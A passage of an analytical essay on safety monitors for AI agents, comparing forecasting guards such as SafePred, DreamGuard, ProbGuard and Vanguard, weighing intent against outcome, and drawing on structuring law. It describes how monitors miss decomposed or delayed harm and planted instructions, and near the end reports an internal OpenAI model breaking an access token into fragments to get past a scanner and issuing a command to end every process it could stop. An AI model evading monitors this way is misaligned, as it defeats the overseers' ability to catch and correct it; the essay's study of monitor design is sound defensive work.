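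The rule needs an adjustment for sequences already under way. Once backups are off and log retention is shorter, the probability of permanent loss may stay above 1% whatever the agent does next. The rule would then block even harmless actions, such as reading a calendar. A better monitor would also forecast the outcome without the action, and block only actions that make the prohibited end state more likely.

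The claim that predicting outcomes doesn't require inferring anyone's purpose also holds better late in a sequence than early. When the agent is about to delete the table, the monitor only has to predict how a computer system will behave. After the first request, whether the company will lose its records depends mostly on what the employee asks for next, which depends on what he wants. An early forecast therefore includes an estimate of his purpose, at least implicitly.

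### SafePred, step by step

Several recent guards forecast outcomes with a world model, which predicts what an action will change before the agent carries it out. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a guard for agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. One of its motivating examples is an agent that clears logs, leaving a later audit with nothing to trace. The employee in DATABASE does something similar.

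Before the agent starts work, a language model turns the organisation's safety documents into a structured list of policies and merges duplicates. SafePred adds a general policy that every action must serve the user's task. Whenever the agent proposes an action, a language model acting as the world model receives the action, a description of the current screen, the task, the policies, the agent's plan and its most recent steps. The experiments included up to seven of these steps.

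The world model then writes two predictions. One describes the immediate change on the screen, such as a dialog opening or a file closing. The other describes the longer-term effect, namely whether the action advances the task, creates an obstacle or does something irreversible. SafePred doesn't simulate the steps in between, because errors in predicted screens build up from one step to the next.

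Next, the world model lists the policies that the predicted results would violate, and SafePred turns the violations into a risk score. In the published cases, the agent may act if the score is 0.7 or lower. Otherwise, SafePred returns an explanation and a suggested alternative. The agent then revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a fixed number of attempts.

In one case, a user asked the agent to create and test a script that would make a directory read-only. The agent proposed to save the script and run it with administrator rights. The world model predicted that a password prompt would appear and that the agent would type the literal word "password" into it. The login would probably fail, and a credential might end up in a log. Although none of the commands was dangerous in itself, SafePred scored the action 0.8 and blocked it because of this step, which the agent had not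 yet taken. The agent then proposed to stop at the prompt and let the user type the password.

The outcome rule requires a probability, but SafePred describes its score as the severity of the predicted risk. The published cases give 0.8 both to emailing material to a stranger because a document contained an instruction to do so and to clicking repeatedly on a bookmark dialog without making progress. A company couldn't set β from its costs using a score that rates these actions as equally serious.

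SafePred also relies partly on purpose. Its world model takes the task and the agent's stated reasoning as input, and its general policy tests whether an action serves the user's goal. SafePred is designed on the assumption that risks come from the environment or from the agent's own mistakes, so it judges actions against the user's goal without questioning the goal itself. In PERMIT, drafting the contract fully serves the manager's task, so it would pass that test.

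SafePred raised the share of tasks in which a GPT-4o agent obeyed the policies from 87% to 99% on OS-Harm, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and from 54.8% to 97.6% on WASP, a benchmark of instructions planted in web pages. HarmonyGuard, which judges the agent's present behaviour without a forecast, reached 93% on OS-Harm and 92.9% on WASP. SafePred also raised the share of tasks the agent completed, from 22% to 35% on OS-Harm and from 63.1% to 97.6% on WASP, probably because it gave a blocked agent advice as well as a refusal.

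The evidence about delayed harm is much thinner. Chen and colleagues picked out 44 OS-Harm tasks whose risks appear late, such as insecure code or careless changes to file permissions. Without any guard, the agent complied in 41 of the 44 (93.2%), and HarmonyGuard did no better. SafePred reached 100%, a gain of three tasks on the set that best tests its central idea. A generic safety prompt also reached 100%, but the agent then completed only 2.3% of the tasks. SafePred nearly doubled the number of tokens (the units of text a language model processes) and roughly tripled the running time.

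### Other ways to make the forecast

Calling a large language model before every action is slow. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of those calls with a small recurrent network, which keeps a fixed-size numerical summary of the run and updates it after each step. For each proposed action, the network predicts the next summary and derives two scores from it, one for whether the action is itself hazardous and one for whether the run is heading towards a hazard.

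To train the longer-range score, the researchers gave the hazardous step a label of 1, a step *d* places earlier a label of exp(−(*d* − 1)/ρ), and steps beyond a fixed distance a label of 0. The parameter ρ controls how quickly the label shrinks. DreamGuard sets its alarm threshold for whole runs. It takes the highest score from each run in a set of safe runs and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of those runs would trigger an alarm at any point. This matters because a small false-positive rate per step can become a large one over fifty steps.

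DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per call. On held-out runs from SafetyDrift, Dhodapkar and Pishori's benchmark, it intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of unsafe runs and flagged 3.7% of safe ones. Those percentages are consistent with a test set of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, and DreamGuard had trained on other runs from the same benchmark. On ASSE-Security, which it had not trained on, it intervened in time in 34.8% of unsafe runs. On AgentDojo, which it had not trained on either, it flagged 29.4% of safe runs, so its threshold for flagging runs did not transfer well.

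Lin and colleagues also ran SafePred on the SafetyDrift runs. It flagged 37% of the unsafe runs and 44.4% of the safe ones, so its warnings were useless there. Lin and colleagues are a rival team, and they tested SafePred on tool calls instead of the desktop screens it was built for. Even so, the gap between this result and 99% compliance suggests that a guard's record in one setting is a poor guide to its performance in another.

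The approach closest to the written rule is probabilistic model checking, which calculates the chance that a system will ever enter a forbidden state. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; previously called Pro2Guard) describes each moment of a run by a set of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. It counts how often each combination of facts leads to each other combination in recorded runs, and uses these counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. The monitor intervenes when the probability of staying safe from the present state falls below a threshold.

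A made-up version of DATABASE shows the calculation. Suppose that in past runs where the table existed but had no fresh backup, the next step deleted the table 2% of the time, restored a backup 10% of the time and changed neither 88% of the time. Let *x* be the probability that the agent deletes the table before a backup returns. Then

*x* = 0.02 + 0.88*x*, so *x* = 0.02/0.12, or about 17%.

With β at 5%, the monitor would intervene as soon as the backups were off, before anyone had mentioned deleting the table.

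In tests with household agents, ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% when it re-prompted the agent, and the agent kept 80.4% of its usual task completion. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.6% but lowered task completion further. In simulated driving, ProbGuard predicted violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that raised no false alarms.

In these settings, experts can list the relevant facts and past runs resemble future ones. If nobody had included backups among the facts in DATABASE, the monitor couldn't distinguish a run with backups from one without. ProbGuard also relies on experts to define the unsafe states, so it can't warn of any they leave out. An attacker who chooses an unusual route is also harder to predict, because the frequencies come from runs he had no part in.

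*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies forecasting to agents that operate phones. Its world model takes the current screen and predicts the next one as a text description, which requires less computation than generating an image and keeps the details that matter for safety. The model then labels the proposed action safe or unsafe. SeerGuard also screens the user's instruction for malicious intent before the agent starts, so it adds a little of the purpose rule to the outcome rule.

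On a benchmark of 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk phone tasks, SeerGuard lowered the cost score of an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.347 to 0.135 (lower is better) and raised its combined safety and usefulness score from 0.191 to 0.596. The published scores imply that the agent completed about 43% of the high-risk tasks without SeerGuard and 13% with it. With SeerGuard, the agent also refused about 17% of the low-risk tasks, up from almost none.

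Most of that improvement came from judging actions. The cost score was 0.141 when SeerGuard judged only actions and 0.310 when it screened only instructions. Yu and colleagues relabelled the 150 high-risk tasks by hand and found that the danger was evident from the instruction in only 14. In the other 136, it appeared only after the agent started working. For example, a request to check the latest post led the agent to a planted instruction to buy shares.

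*JANUS* trains a guard, called Vanguard, to forecast and judge together. Vanguard summarises how the run will probably continue, then gives a verdict based on the run so far and the summary. During training, half of the reward for a summary depends on how closely it matches what happened next, and half on whether it leads to a correct verdict. The training data includes malicious tasks divided among several user requests, so Vanguard also learns to recognise decomposition.

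Across four benchmarks, attacks succeeded or agents behaved unsafely in 7.1% of cases on average with Vanguard, compared with 23% with six other defences and 39.7% with no guard. On AgentLAB, Jiang and colleagues' benchmark of long attacks, the rate fell from 28.8% without a guard to 8.8% with Vanguard. The largest difference was on LPS-Bench, which tests whether computer-using agents notice risks while planning. Vanguard reduced the failure rate from 84.2% to 7.5%, while the best other defence reduced it to 32.3%.

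Xiong and colleagues also tested whether the forecast contributed. When they removed the summary before the verdict, the failure rate on LPS-Bench rose from 7.5% to 16.3%. Some of that increase may come from removing an input that the model had learned to expect. A version without any anticipation had a failure rate of 21.1%. When the researchers supplied a summary of what actually happened next, the rate was 5.3%, so the guard sometimes gave a wrong verdict even with an accurate account of the future.

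### When forecasts become binding

A guard can improve safety even if its forecasts are poor, because any interruption gives an agent a chance to reconsider. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) at the Harbin Institute of Technology investigated this in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They ran four agents in three ways: without forecasts, with a forecasting tool the agent could choose to consult, and with binding forecasts, where the guard blocked any proposed action whose forecast was bad enough and required a new proposal. The forecasting method followed SafePred. By default, the same model served as agent and forecaster.

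The table shows results for digital office work. The safety score measures how well the agent stayed within limits on tools, resources and the flow of information. The completion score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Agent | Safety, none | Safety, optional | Safety, binding | Completion, none | Completion, optional | Completion, binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
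| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Binding forecasts raised all four agents' safety scores by 2.7 to 10.1 points. Completion fell for three agents and barely changed for Gemini-3.7-Flash. The binding version used 6.31 times as many tokens as the version without forecasts because the guard checked each proposal and every revision.

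In simulated household tasks, the gains were much less consistent. The share of runs in which the agent both finished the task and passed every safety check rose from 20.4% to 33% for Gemini-3.7-Flash, but fell for the other three models. It fell by less than two percentage points for two of them and by about seven for GLM-5.3-Flash.

Forecasts did little good when agents could choose whether to use them. In the office tasks, agents consulted the forecasting tool in 25% to 47% of runs. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but the recorded rate of replacing an unsafe action with a safe one was only 0% to 20%. Agents sometimes treated the forecast as reassurance. In one run, an agent asked about a compliance report it was ready to file, received a risk score of zero and filed it, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule. These results are a reason to let forecasts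 block actions, as the outcome rule already does.

Zhao and colleagues then altered the binding forecasts. In one version, they replaced the explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contained several folders, and removed the risk score and the advice. With Qwen3.5-27B, the safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The researchers conclude that safety gains can persist without informative predictions.

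However, the tampering left the guard's original verdict in place, so the guard still blocked actions based on the real forecast. The result shows that this agent didn't need to understand a block to behave more safely, though it did need the explanation to finish its work. It doesn't show that the forecast was irrelevant to the choice of what to block. GLM-5.3-Flash showed the same pattern, but Gemini-3.7-Flash scored lower on both safety and completion with unrelated text than with normal forecasts.

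The JANUS experiment appears to conflict with the Harbin experiment because it removed Vanguard's summary, which changed the information used to reach the verdict. The Harbin experiment changed only what the agent read after the verdict.

Another version reversed the verdicts as well, so the guard allowed the actions it would have blocked and blocked the rest. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. An agent that can hardly do anything breaks few rules, so a high safety score is weak evidence of good foresight unless the agent also gets its work done. The most useful comparison would have been a guard that blocked equally often but at random. The study doesn't include one, so its results don't show how much of the benefit came from foresight and how much from making the agent try again.

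In the final variation, instead of forecasting the result of each proposed action, the researchers ran it in a separate copy of the environment and checked the result against the safety rules. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score was 84.7, almost the same as with ordinary forecasts, so violations remained even when the feedback came from the action's real effects. But the test covered one action at a time and used only the checks available at that moment. It provides little evidence about forecasts of the end state, since an action can pass every check today and still be part of a sequence that destroys the records on Friday.

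One household run shows a weakness that bears more directly on the outcome rule. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulated strip had no working switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the guard noted that the strip was still live but scored the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, partly because pouring was the core of the task. The agent poured, and the run failed both the safety check and the task. The danger was the same both times, so a consistent forecast of the end state should have blocked both attempts.

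### Forecasting more than one step ahead

Zhao and colleagues also measured forecasts separately from their effect on agents. They gave seven models the first part of a recorded run and asked whether the action just proposed, or a particular later one, would be risky. In the office runs, they asked about actions up to five places after the proposed one. For several models, recall (the share of risky actions that the model identified) was much lower for later actions than for the proposed one. Overall accuracy often stayed high because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a model that never warns is 95% accurate but identifies none of the risky ones. Qwen-AgentWorld was built to simulate the environments that agents work in, and its recall stayed comparatively steady.

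An end state is harder to predict the more steps away it is. Suppose a monitor foresees each step correctly with probability 0.9, the errors are independent, and the forecast is right only if every step is right. The probability of a correct forecast is then 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, over six steps and 0.12 over twenty. Even at 0.99 per step, it would be only 0.82 over twenty.

A supporter of the outcome rule can reply that the end state rarely depends on every step. The records are lost whether the thief shortens the log retention before or after he turns off the backups, so a monitor that predicts the wrong order is still right about the result. The Harbin test doesn't give credit for this, because each question covered one numbered action. If a model predicted that an agent would publish private data at the third action and the agent did so at the fourth, the test could count a missed risk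 and a false alarm, even though the model had predicted the harm. PreAct-Bench is closer to the outcome rule because models must forecast the outcome from only the steps before the first overtly unethical one.

Another reply is to predict the distant result directly, as SafePred does. The Harbin study compared this with forecasting one step at a time, and neither was consistently better. For Qwen3.5-27B at the most distant office action, with the full safety rules available, the direct method found more of the risky actions but was less accurate overall.

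The monitor also doesn't always have to look far ahead, because it can sometimes wait until the last point at which someone can still prevent the harm. In DATABASE, that point is the request to delete the table. By then the monitor has to predict only one step, so its chance of being right is 0.9 instead of 0.53 in the example above, and it can check directly whether a fresh backup exists. If it waits that long, the company must turn its backups on again and may already have lost some logs, but the refund records are still there.

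## The case for using both judgements together

Early in a sequence, a monitor that forecasts the end state has to guess what the user will ask for next. In PERMIT, the user's purpose matters even at the last step. When the manager schedules the fee, the monitor can be nearly certain that the consultancy will receive it, but the payment does harm only if it buys influence over the permit, which depends on the manager's purpose.

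Judging purpose, in turn, depends on predicting outcomes. A list of prohibited purposes is largely a list of results that no one may try to bring about. Companies forbid stealing customer data or bribing officials because of what happens when someone succeeds. A monitor also can't determine that the thief's three steps are meant to destroy records unless it can predict that they would destroy them.

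### The joint estimate

Let *h*ₜ be the sequence so far, including the action the agent now proposes. The law of total probability then gives

P(harm | *h*ₜ) = Σ P(*g* | *h*ₜ) × P(harm | *g*, *h*ₜ), summed over every possible purpose *g*.

Intent inference gives the probability of each purpose, using the Bayesian update described earlier, and outcome prediction gives the probability of harm if the person directing the agent has that purpose.

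In the PERMIT example, the probability of a corrupt purpose was about 6% after the fourth request. Suppose a corrupt purpose leads to harm with probability 0.8, since the official might refuse the money or an accountant might stop it. Suppose an honest purpose leads to harm with probability 0.001, since an official might favour the firm out of gratitude even if nobody planned it. Then

P(harm | *h*ₜ) = 0.06 × 0.8 + 0.94 × 0.001 ≈ 0.049, or about 4.9%.

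The corrupt purpose accounts for 98% of that risk, so the monitor would gain most from learning more about the purpose. In DATABASE, most of the risk could instead come from honest mistakes. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the employee is a thief, in which case the records are lost with probability 0.95, and a 2% chance that an honest employee is wrong about the data having moved safely. The total risk of loss is 0.0095 + 0.0198, or about 2.9%, and two-thirds of it comes from honest mistakes. Checking for a working copy is then more useful than investigating the employee, and finding one lowers the risk from both theft and mistakes.

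A supporter of the outcome rule could object that this formula is just the outcome rule with the guess about purpose written out. That is mathematically true, at least when the list of prohibited end states captures the harm. If the probability of harm is the same under every purpose, the monitor doesn't need to estimate purposes. If prohibited purposes always lead to harm and permitted ones never do, the formula gives the same probability as the purpose rule. Most sequences fall between these extremes, and a developer who estimates the two factors separately can test each estimate.

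### Block, ask, delay or allow

The threshold β = *C*/(*C* + *L*) applies when a monitor can only block or allow an action. But a monitor can also ask the agent's owner (the person or organisation the agent works for) a question, or delay the action. In PERMIT the owner is the firm, and it matters who answers on its behalf.

Suppose a bribe would cost the firm €50,000, stopping an honest payment would cost €1,000, and asking a question would cost €50 of someone's time. The manager will say the payment is honest whether it is or not. The compliance officer can look up the official's disclosures, but still clears one bribe in five and stops one honest payment in twenty. These figures, like the probabilities, are invented.

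| Response at a 4.9% risk of harm | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Allow the payment | €2,450 |
| Block the payment | €951 |
| Ask the manager | €2,500 |
| Ask the compliance officer | €588 |

With these costs, the monitor should allow the payment if the risk is below about 0.25%, ask the compliance officer if it is between 0.25% and 8.2%, and block the payment if it is higher. If there were nobody to ask, it should block everything above 2%. *Value of Information* (2026) gives the general test, which compares the best decision after an answer with the best decision without one, averaged over the user's possible intents. Here, the officer's answer lowers the expected cost by €413, from €951 to €538, and asking costs €50.

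*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes the same pattern geometrically. Each response's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against the probability. The best response at any probability is the one with the highest line, so a response whose line is never highest is never chosen. Asking the manager is never the best response here because his answer carries no information. *CAPTURE* (2026) proves that asking can beat every rule that decides without asking, even if some answers are wrong, provided that asking reduces utility only slightly and the answers are accurate enough. But the proof assumes errors are equally likely in both directions, whereas a corrupt manager's errors all favour the payment.

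Referring every uncertain case to a person would also be a mistake. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a system should hand a case to an expert when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the added loss from asking. If nobody at the firm can see the disclosures, a human reviewer may judge the case no better than the monitor.

Delay is the best response when waiting causes few problems and someone can still prevent the harm afterwards. The fee isn't due until next week, so the agent can prepare the payment and hold it while the officer checks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) notes that an agent can continue with other work while it waits for an answer. In DATABASE, the agent could rename the table now and delete it in thirty days. But if the shorter log retention applies during those thirty days, the entries that could identify the thief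 will expire, so the monitor has to hold back that change too.

The chance to intervene later also affects how the monitor should treat early steps. After the first PERMIT request, the formula gives a risk of about 0.26%, just enough to justify a question under the thresholds above. But a list of officials doesn't commit the firm to anything, and the monitor will have three more chances to intervene. It should count the full €50,000 only at the last step where someone can still prevent the bribe. Before that, the cost of allowing a step is the expected cost of the best response available later.

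For ordinary misunderstandings, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes that an agent may do best to act without asking if the user can easily correct it afterwards. This conclusion depends on the user wanting the correction.

Existing guards are not very good at choosing when to ask. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) divided agents' actions into ones to execute, ones to ask about because their intent or target is unclear, and ones to refuse because they are unacceptable whatever the user intends. The strongest general-purpose models chose the right response about 70% to 73% of the time. Small open-weight models executed more than 56% of the actions they should have asked about. The researchers trained a guard with an adjustable threshold, so a company can make it ask more or less often without weakening its refusals.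 They also warn that routine interruptions teach people to approve serious alerts without thinking. If that happened to the compliance officer, he would clear more than one bribe in five.

### Checking behaviour against an authorised purpose

Several recent designs combine a judgement about purpose with one about what an action does, without calculating a joint probability. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) first use a language model to turn the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's configuration into an intent profile. The profile covers the agent's mission, its permitted tasks, how it may use tools and data, and what it must not do. If the sources conflict, the organisation's policies override the role, and the role overrides the configuration.

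The trusted sources don't include the user's request. A monitor compares the request with the profile and labels it benign, out of scope, abusive or malicious, where "abusive" means a deliberate attempt to use the agent for another purpose. The Microsoft researchers tested this on 887 synthetic interactions with 35 agents. They measured macro-F1, the average across the four labels of a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A classifier that read the original policies and configuration scored 45%, while one that read the profile scored 79%. The largest gain was on out-of-scope requests, many of which the first classifier had mistaken for benign ones.

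Copty and colleagues also tested a monitor on about 10,500 completed runs from the AgentDojo benchmark. With the profile, its AUC for detecting successful attacks was 0.949, compared with 0.909 for AlignmentCheck, a monitor that uses the user's request as its standard. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, 75.9% of the profile monitor's flags were correct, compared with 95.9% of AlignmentCheck's. The scores aren't calibrated to a common scale, so a developer couldn't put them directly into the joint formula as probabilities. Only 97 runs contained no attack, so the test is weak evidence about false alarms in ordinary work.

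A narrower approach is to check the evidence behind each tool call. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes ProvenanceGuard, a monitor that checks three things before the agent changes anything. The tool has to suit the current subtask. Values such as the payee and the amount have to come from the user's request or from earlier results. The context has to leave only one reasonable action, so that the agent isn't guessing what the user meant. If a user wants to request $30 from Daniel and the agent picks the tool for sending money, the tool fails the first check.

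Across 11 language models, ProvenanceGuard missed an average of 2.1% of the misaligned runs on Agent-SafetyBench, compared with 44.3% when the model simply judged the action. On WorkBench, it missed 18.7% of misaligned runs instead of 32.4%, and interrupted 13.0% of successful runs instead of 31.2%. It interrupted slightly more of the acceptable runs on Agent-SafetyBench, but there were only 34 of them, too few to tell whether the difference was real.

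ProvenanceGuard skips tools that only read information, and it can't assess text that the agent composes. In PERMIT, it would therefore check neither of the two searches nor the wording of the contract. The payee, amount and date of the fee would all trace back to the manager's requests, so the payment would pass. ProvenanceGuard also takes the current subtask from the agent's own plan. If an instruction hidden in a support ticket has already led the agent to plan to disable the backups, the tool for disabling them will fit the plan. She et al. acknowledge this weakness, and they designed the monitor for settings without attackers.

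*Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) separates authorisation from consequences more explicitly. Its system, Veer, protects web agents from dark patterns, interface tricks that steer people into choices they didn't intend. A language model first extracts what the user has authorised, citing words from the request for each item. Web pages can help identify what the request refers to but can't add permissions. Veer then predicts the consequence of each proposed action and judges whether the user authorised it. For example, if a shop has added an unrequested warranty to the basket, checking out is part of the user's task but would also buy something the user didn't want.

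Veer responds by removing the warranty, confirming that the basket has changed and letting the agent carry on. On 88 tasks with one dark pattern each, agents finished without falling for the trick 85.2% of the time with Veer, 69.3% with the best alternative defence and 60.2% with no defence. With a version of Veer that blocked the action instead of repairing the page, the rate fell to 50.0%. Repairing the page, where possible, can therefore work better than blocking the action.

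But Veer doesn't count effects that require a separate later action. This keeps it from treating a harmless click as harmful because of something the agent may never do. It also makes Veer unsuitable for detecting decomposition without some change, because turning off the backups in DATABASE loses no records until someone deletes the table.

OpenAI's monitor checks whole trajectories for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a constraint set by the user. This standard draws on both judgements, since trying to get around a limit is a purpose and the limit often exists to prevent a particular outcome. When the monitor pauses a session, the user can inspect it and resume it if the alarm was false.

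OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of internal environments where the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. It did not publish a catch rate or a false-positive rate. One missed action was a command to end every process the model had permission to stop. The command timed out before taking effect, so a forecast made before it ran might have rated it as more serious.

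### When the owner's purpose is the problem

These designs rely on an authorised purpose, so they can help when the danger comes from a planted instruction, a deceptive web page or the agent's own error. In PERMIT, though, the user is the manager behind the bribe, and he authorised every step and wants the result. ProvenanceGuard and Veer would use his requests as the standard, and a monitor that paused the session and alerted the user would alert him.

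An intent profile offers more protection because it doesn't rely on the user's honesty. If the firm's policy forbids payments to officials' relatives without approval, the monitor could stop the manager even though he is giving the orders. It couldn't stop him if the directors wanted the bribe and wrote the policy to allow it. Copty and colleagues assume that the policies are authentic, but this doesn't rule out a policy written for a corrupt purpose.

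The restriction then has to come from outside the firm, for instance from the law or the AI company's terms for the agent. The joint formula allows for this because its list of purposes can include bribery whether or not the owner has authorised it. The monitor would estimate the probability of bribery from the agent's steps, treating the owner's declared purpose as evidence that might be false.

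### More errors, and harder appeals

A combined rule can go wrong in more ways than either rule alone. If the monitor's estimates of the probability of a corrupt purpose and of the harm that would follow are both half what they should be, the 4.9% risk in PERMIT becomes about 1.3%. The errors may also reinforce each other if one language model supplies both estimates, because a model that classifies the manager as corrupt will probably also predict severe harm from the payment.

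How much this matters depends on whether it would change the monitor's response. The earlier estimates of the probability of bribery ranged from 2.3% to 29%, depending on how the monitor treated the history, which gives a risk of harm between about 1.9% and 23%. Under the thresholds above, the monitor would ask the compliance officer at a risk of 1.3%, 1.9% or 4.9%, and would block at 23%. Being able to ask makes errors at the lower estimates less harmful, but it doesn't help an honest firm whose estimated risk is 23%.

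Running two separate monitors would force a harsher trade-off than the joint estimate does between catching harmful sequences and allowing harmless ones. Suppose each monitor catches 80% of harmful sequences and flags 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Blocking a sequence when either monitor flags it would stop 96% of harmful sequences, but also 9.75% of harmless ones. Requiring both flags would reduce the share of harmless sequences blocked to 0.25%, but would stop only 64% of harmful ones. The joint estimate accounts for the strength of each signal, so strong evidence about the outcome can make up for weak evidence about the purpose.

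Supporters of the combined rule can also reply that the same errors about purpose occur under the outcome rule, where nobody can inspect them. Separating the judgements makes some mistakes easier to find and correct. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to report separately whether a source of risk is present and whether the agent's action is unsafe. Pramod and colleagues' intent monitor confused the two when it flagged agents that had ignored a planted instruction. StepGuard's training examples included runs that were identical up to the risky step, after which the agent took the unsafe action, refused it or found a safe alternative. The researchers also gave more weight in training to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the guard judged less accurately. This reduced the accuracy gap between the classes from 13 percentage points to 8.

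Appeals are harder to fix. An engineer can respond to a specific objection, such as a missing copy of the table, but not to a bare score of 2.9%, so the monitor has to give a reason. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for computer-using agents, includes a guard that labels each blocked action as unrelated to the task or unsafe, with a short explanation. A joint monitor could do something similar, because the sum shows which purpose and which predicted result contributed most to the risk. It could require the engineer to show that the new system holds the data, and the drainage firm to supply the official's disclosure.

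OSGuard sends its explanation to the agent, which then proposes another action, but a user whom a monitor suspects of bribery needs a person to appeal to. That reviewer should rely on evidence the user doesn't control, such as the permit office's own record of disclosed interests, because a detailed explanation would help a real briber work out which document to forge.

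## Whether the harm lies in the purpose or in the result

An engineer who wants to delete the refund table can answer a monitor's objection by pointing to a working copy, and his reasons then no longer matter. The drainage firm is in a harder position because it has to show why it paid the consultancy. Proving that it paid, that the consultancy wrote a report and that the permit followed isn't enough, since a briber could prove all of that too.

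DATABASE involves a state-defined harm, a condition that someone could check without knowing what anyone wanted. PERMIT involves a purpose-defined harm, which exists only if somebody acted for a particular reason. Changing the reason while keeping every physical fact the same shows which kind a harm is. In DATABASE, the records would still be gone if the thief had only wanted to save on storage. In PERMIT, if the manager had found the consultancy in a trade directory and never learned who owned it, there would be no bribe, even with the same contract, fee and permit.

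In the original honest version of PERMIT, some visible facts do differ, because the official has disclosed his sister's firm and withdrawn from the decision. Those facts are good evidence, but they don't define the harm, because a careless official may fail to disclose an innocent payment, and a corrupt one may withdraw and then pressure a colleague.

### Bribery as an end state

A supporter of the outcome rule can reply that "the firm has paid a bribe" is itself an end state and can go on the prohibited list. That is correct, since it remains true after the bribe that the firm paid it.

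But the monitor still has to make a finding about purpose to recognise that end state. Let *G* be the set of corrupt purposes and *W* the set of outcomes in which the fee reaches the sister's firm before the decision. Then

P(bribe paid | *h*ₜ) = P(*g* ∈ *G* | *h*ₜ) × P(*W* | *g* ∈ *G*, *h*ₜ).

When the fee is certain to arrive, the second factor is 1, so the product equals the probability of a corrupt purpose, about 6% in the earlier example. The outcome rule is then equivalent to the purpose rule.

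The list could instead name a result that doesn't mention the manager's reason, such as "the firm holds a permit that the official would otherwise have refused". This would miss a bribe paid for a permit that the firm would have received anyway, and it would wrongly include cases where an official favours an innocent firm out of gratitude. A monitor also can't check what the official would have done without the fee.

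The testable substitute is to look for any fee paid to an official's relative in the month before a decision. This avoids both problems, but it stops the honest drainage firm and misses a briber who pays five weeks before the decision.

### Four combinations of purpose and result

The table gives each rule's verdict on the last step of DATABASE, assuming that the monitor knows both the purpose and the result.

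| Purpose | Result | Case | Purpose rule | Outcome rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Harmful | The thief deletes the only copy of the refund records | Block | Block |
| Prohibited | Harmless | The thief deletes the table, unaware that the auditors keep a copy | Block | Allow |
| Permitted | Harmful | The engineer deletes the table, wrongly believing that the data has moved | Allow | Block |
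| Permitted | Harmless | The engineer deletes the table after checking the move | Allow | Allow |

The outcome rule does better on the engineer's mistake, since the company wants to keep its records whatever he believed. The case of the thief who doesn't know about the auditors' copy is less clear. Blocking him saves no records, but the company would want to know that an employee had tried to destroy evidence, and he may find the other copy next time. A monitor could report him whether or not it blocked the deletion, and most of the benefit would come from the report, which requires a judgement about purpose.

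The same table doesn't work for PERMIT. Nobody pays a bribe by accident, so if the prohibited result is a bribe, no case combines a permitted purpose with a harmful result. A prohibited purpose can still have a harmless result, such as when the consultancy returns the money. But whenever the fee goes through, whether the result counts as harmful depends only on the purpose.

### A cash threshold and a ban on avoiding it

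Legislators have long had to choose between these two kinds of rule, and US law on cash uses both for the same activity. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. A clerk can apply this rule without considering the customer's reasons, but a customer can easily evade it by splitting a transaction, such as by using $18,000 to buy two cashier's cheques for $9,000 each. If the rule counted a week's transactions together, the customer could still evade it by waiting a week between purchases.

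In 1986 Congress banned the splitting itself, which lawyers call structuring. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* now applies to anyone who structures a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirement. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person was also breaking another law or the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

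The best-known case is the Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 from blackjack and arrived with $100,000 in cash. An official told him that the casino would have to report a cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque. The casino then lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks, where he bought cheques for less than $10,000 each.

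According to the dissenting opinion, at some banks Ratzlaf and his wife tried to buy two cheques, then cancelled when they learned that the bank would have to file a report. This is strong evidence that they wanted to avoid a report. The episode resembles Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, except that the bank changed the situation without meaning to test anyone.

The government never claimed that Ratzlaf had obtained the cash unlawfully, because the prohibited purpose was avoiding the reporting requirement. A monitor's list could include a similar purpose, such as splitting a task to hide it from the monitor. That purpose may be easier to infer than bribery because some of the evidence is in how the user or agent responds to the monitor. When OpenAI's internal model broke an access token into fragments after a scanner had blocked it, an observer could infer that it was trying to evade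 the scanner without knowing its larger aims.

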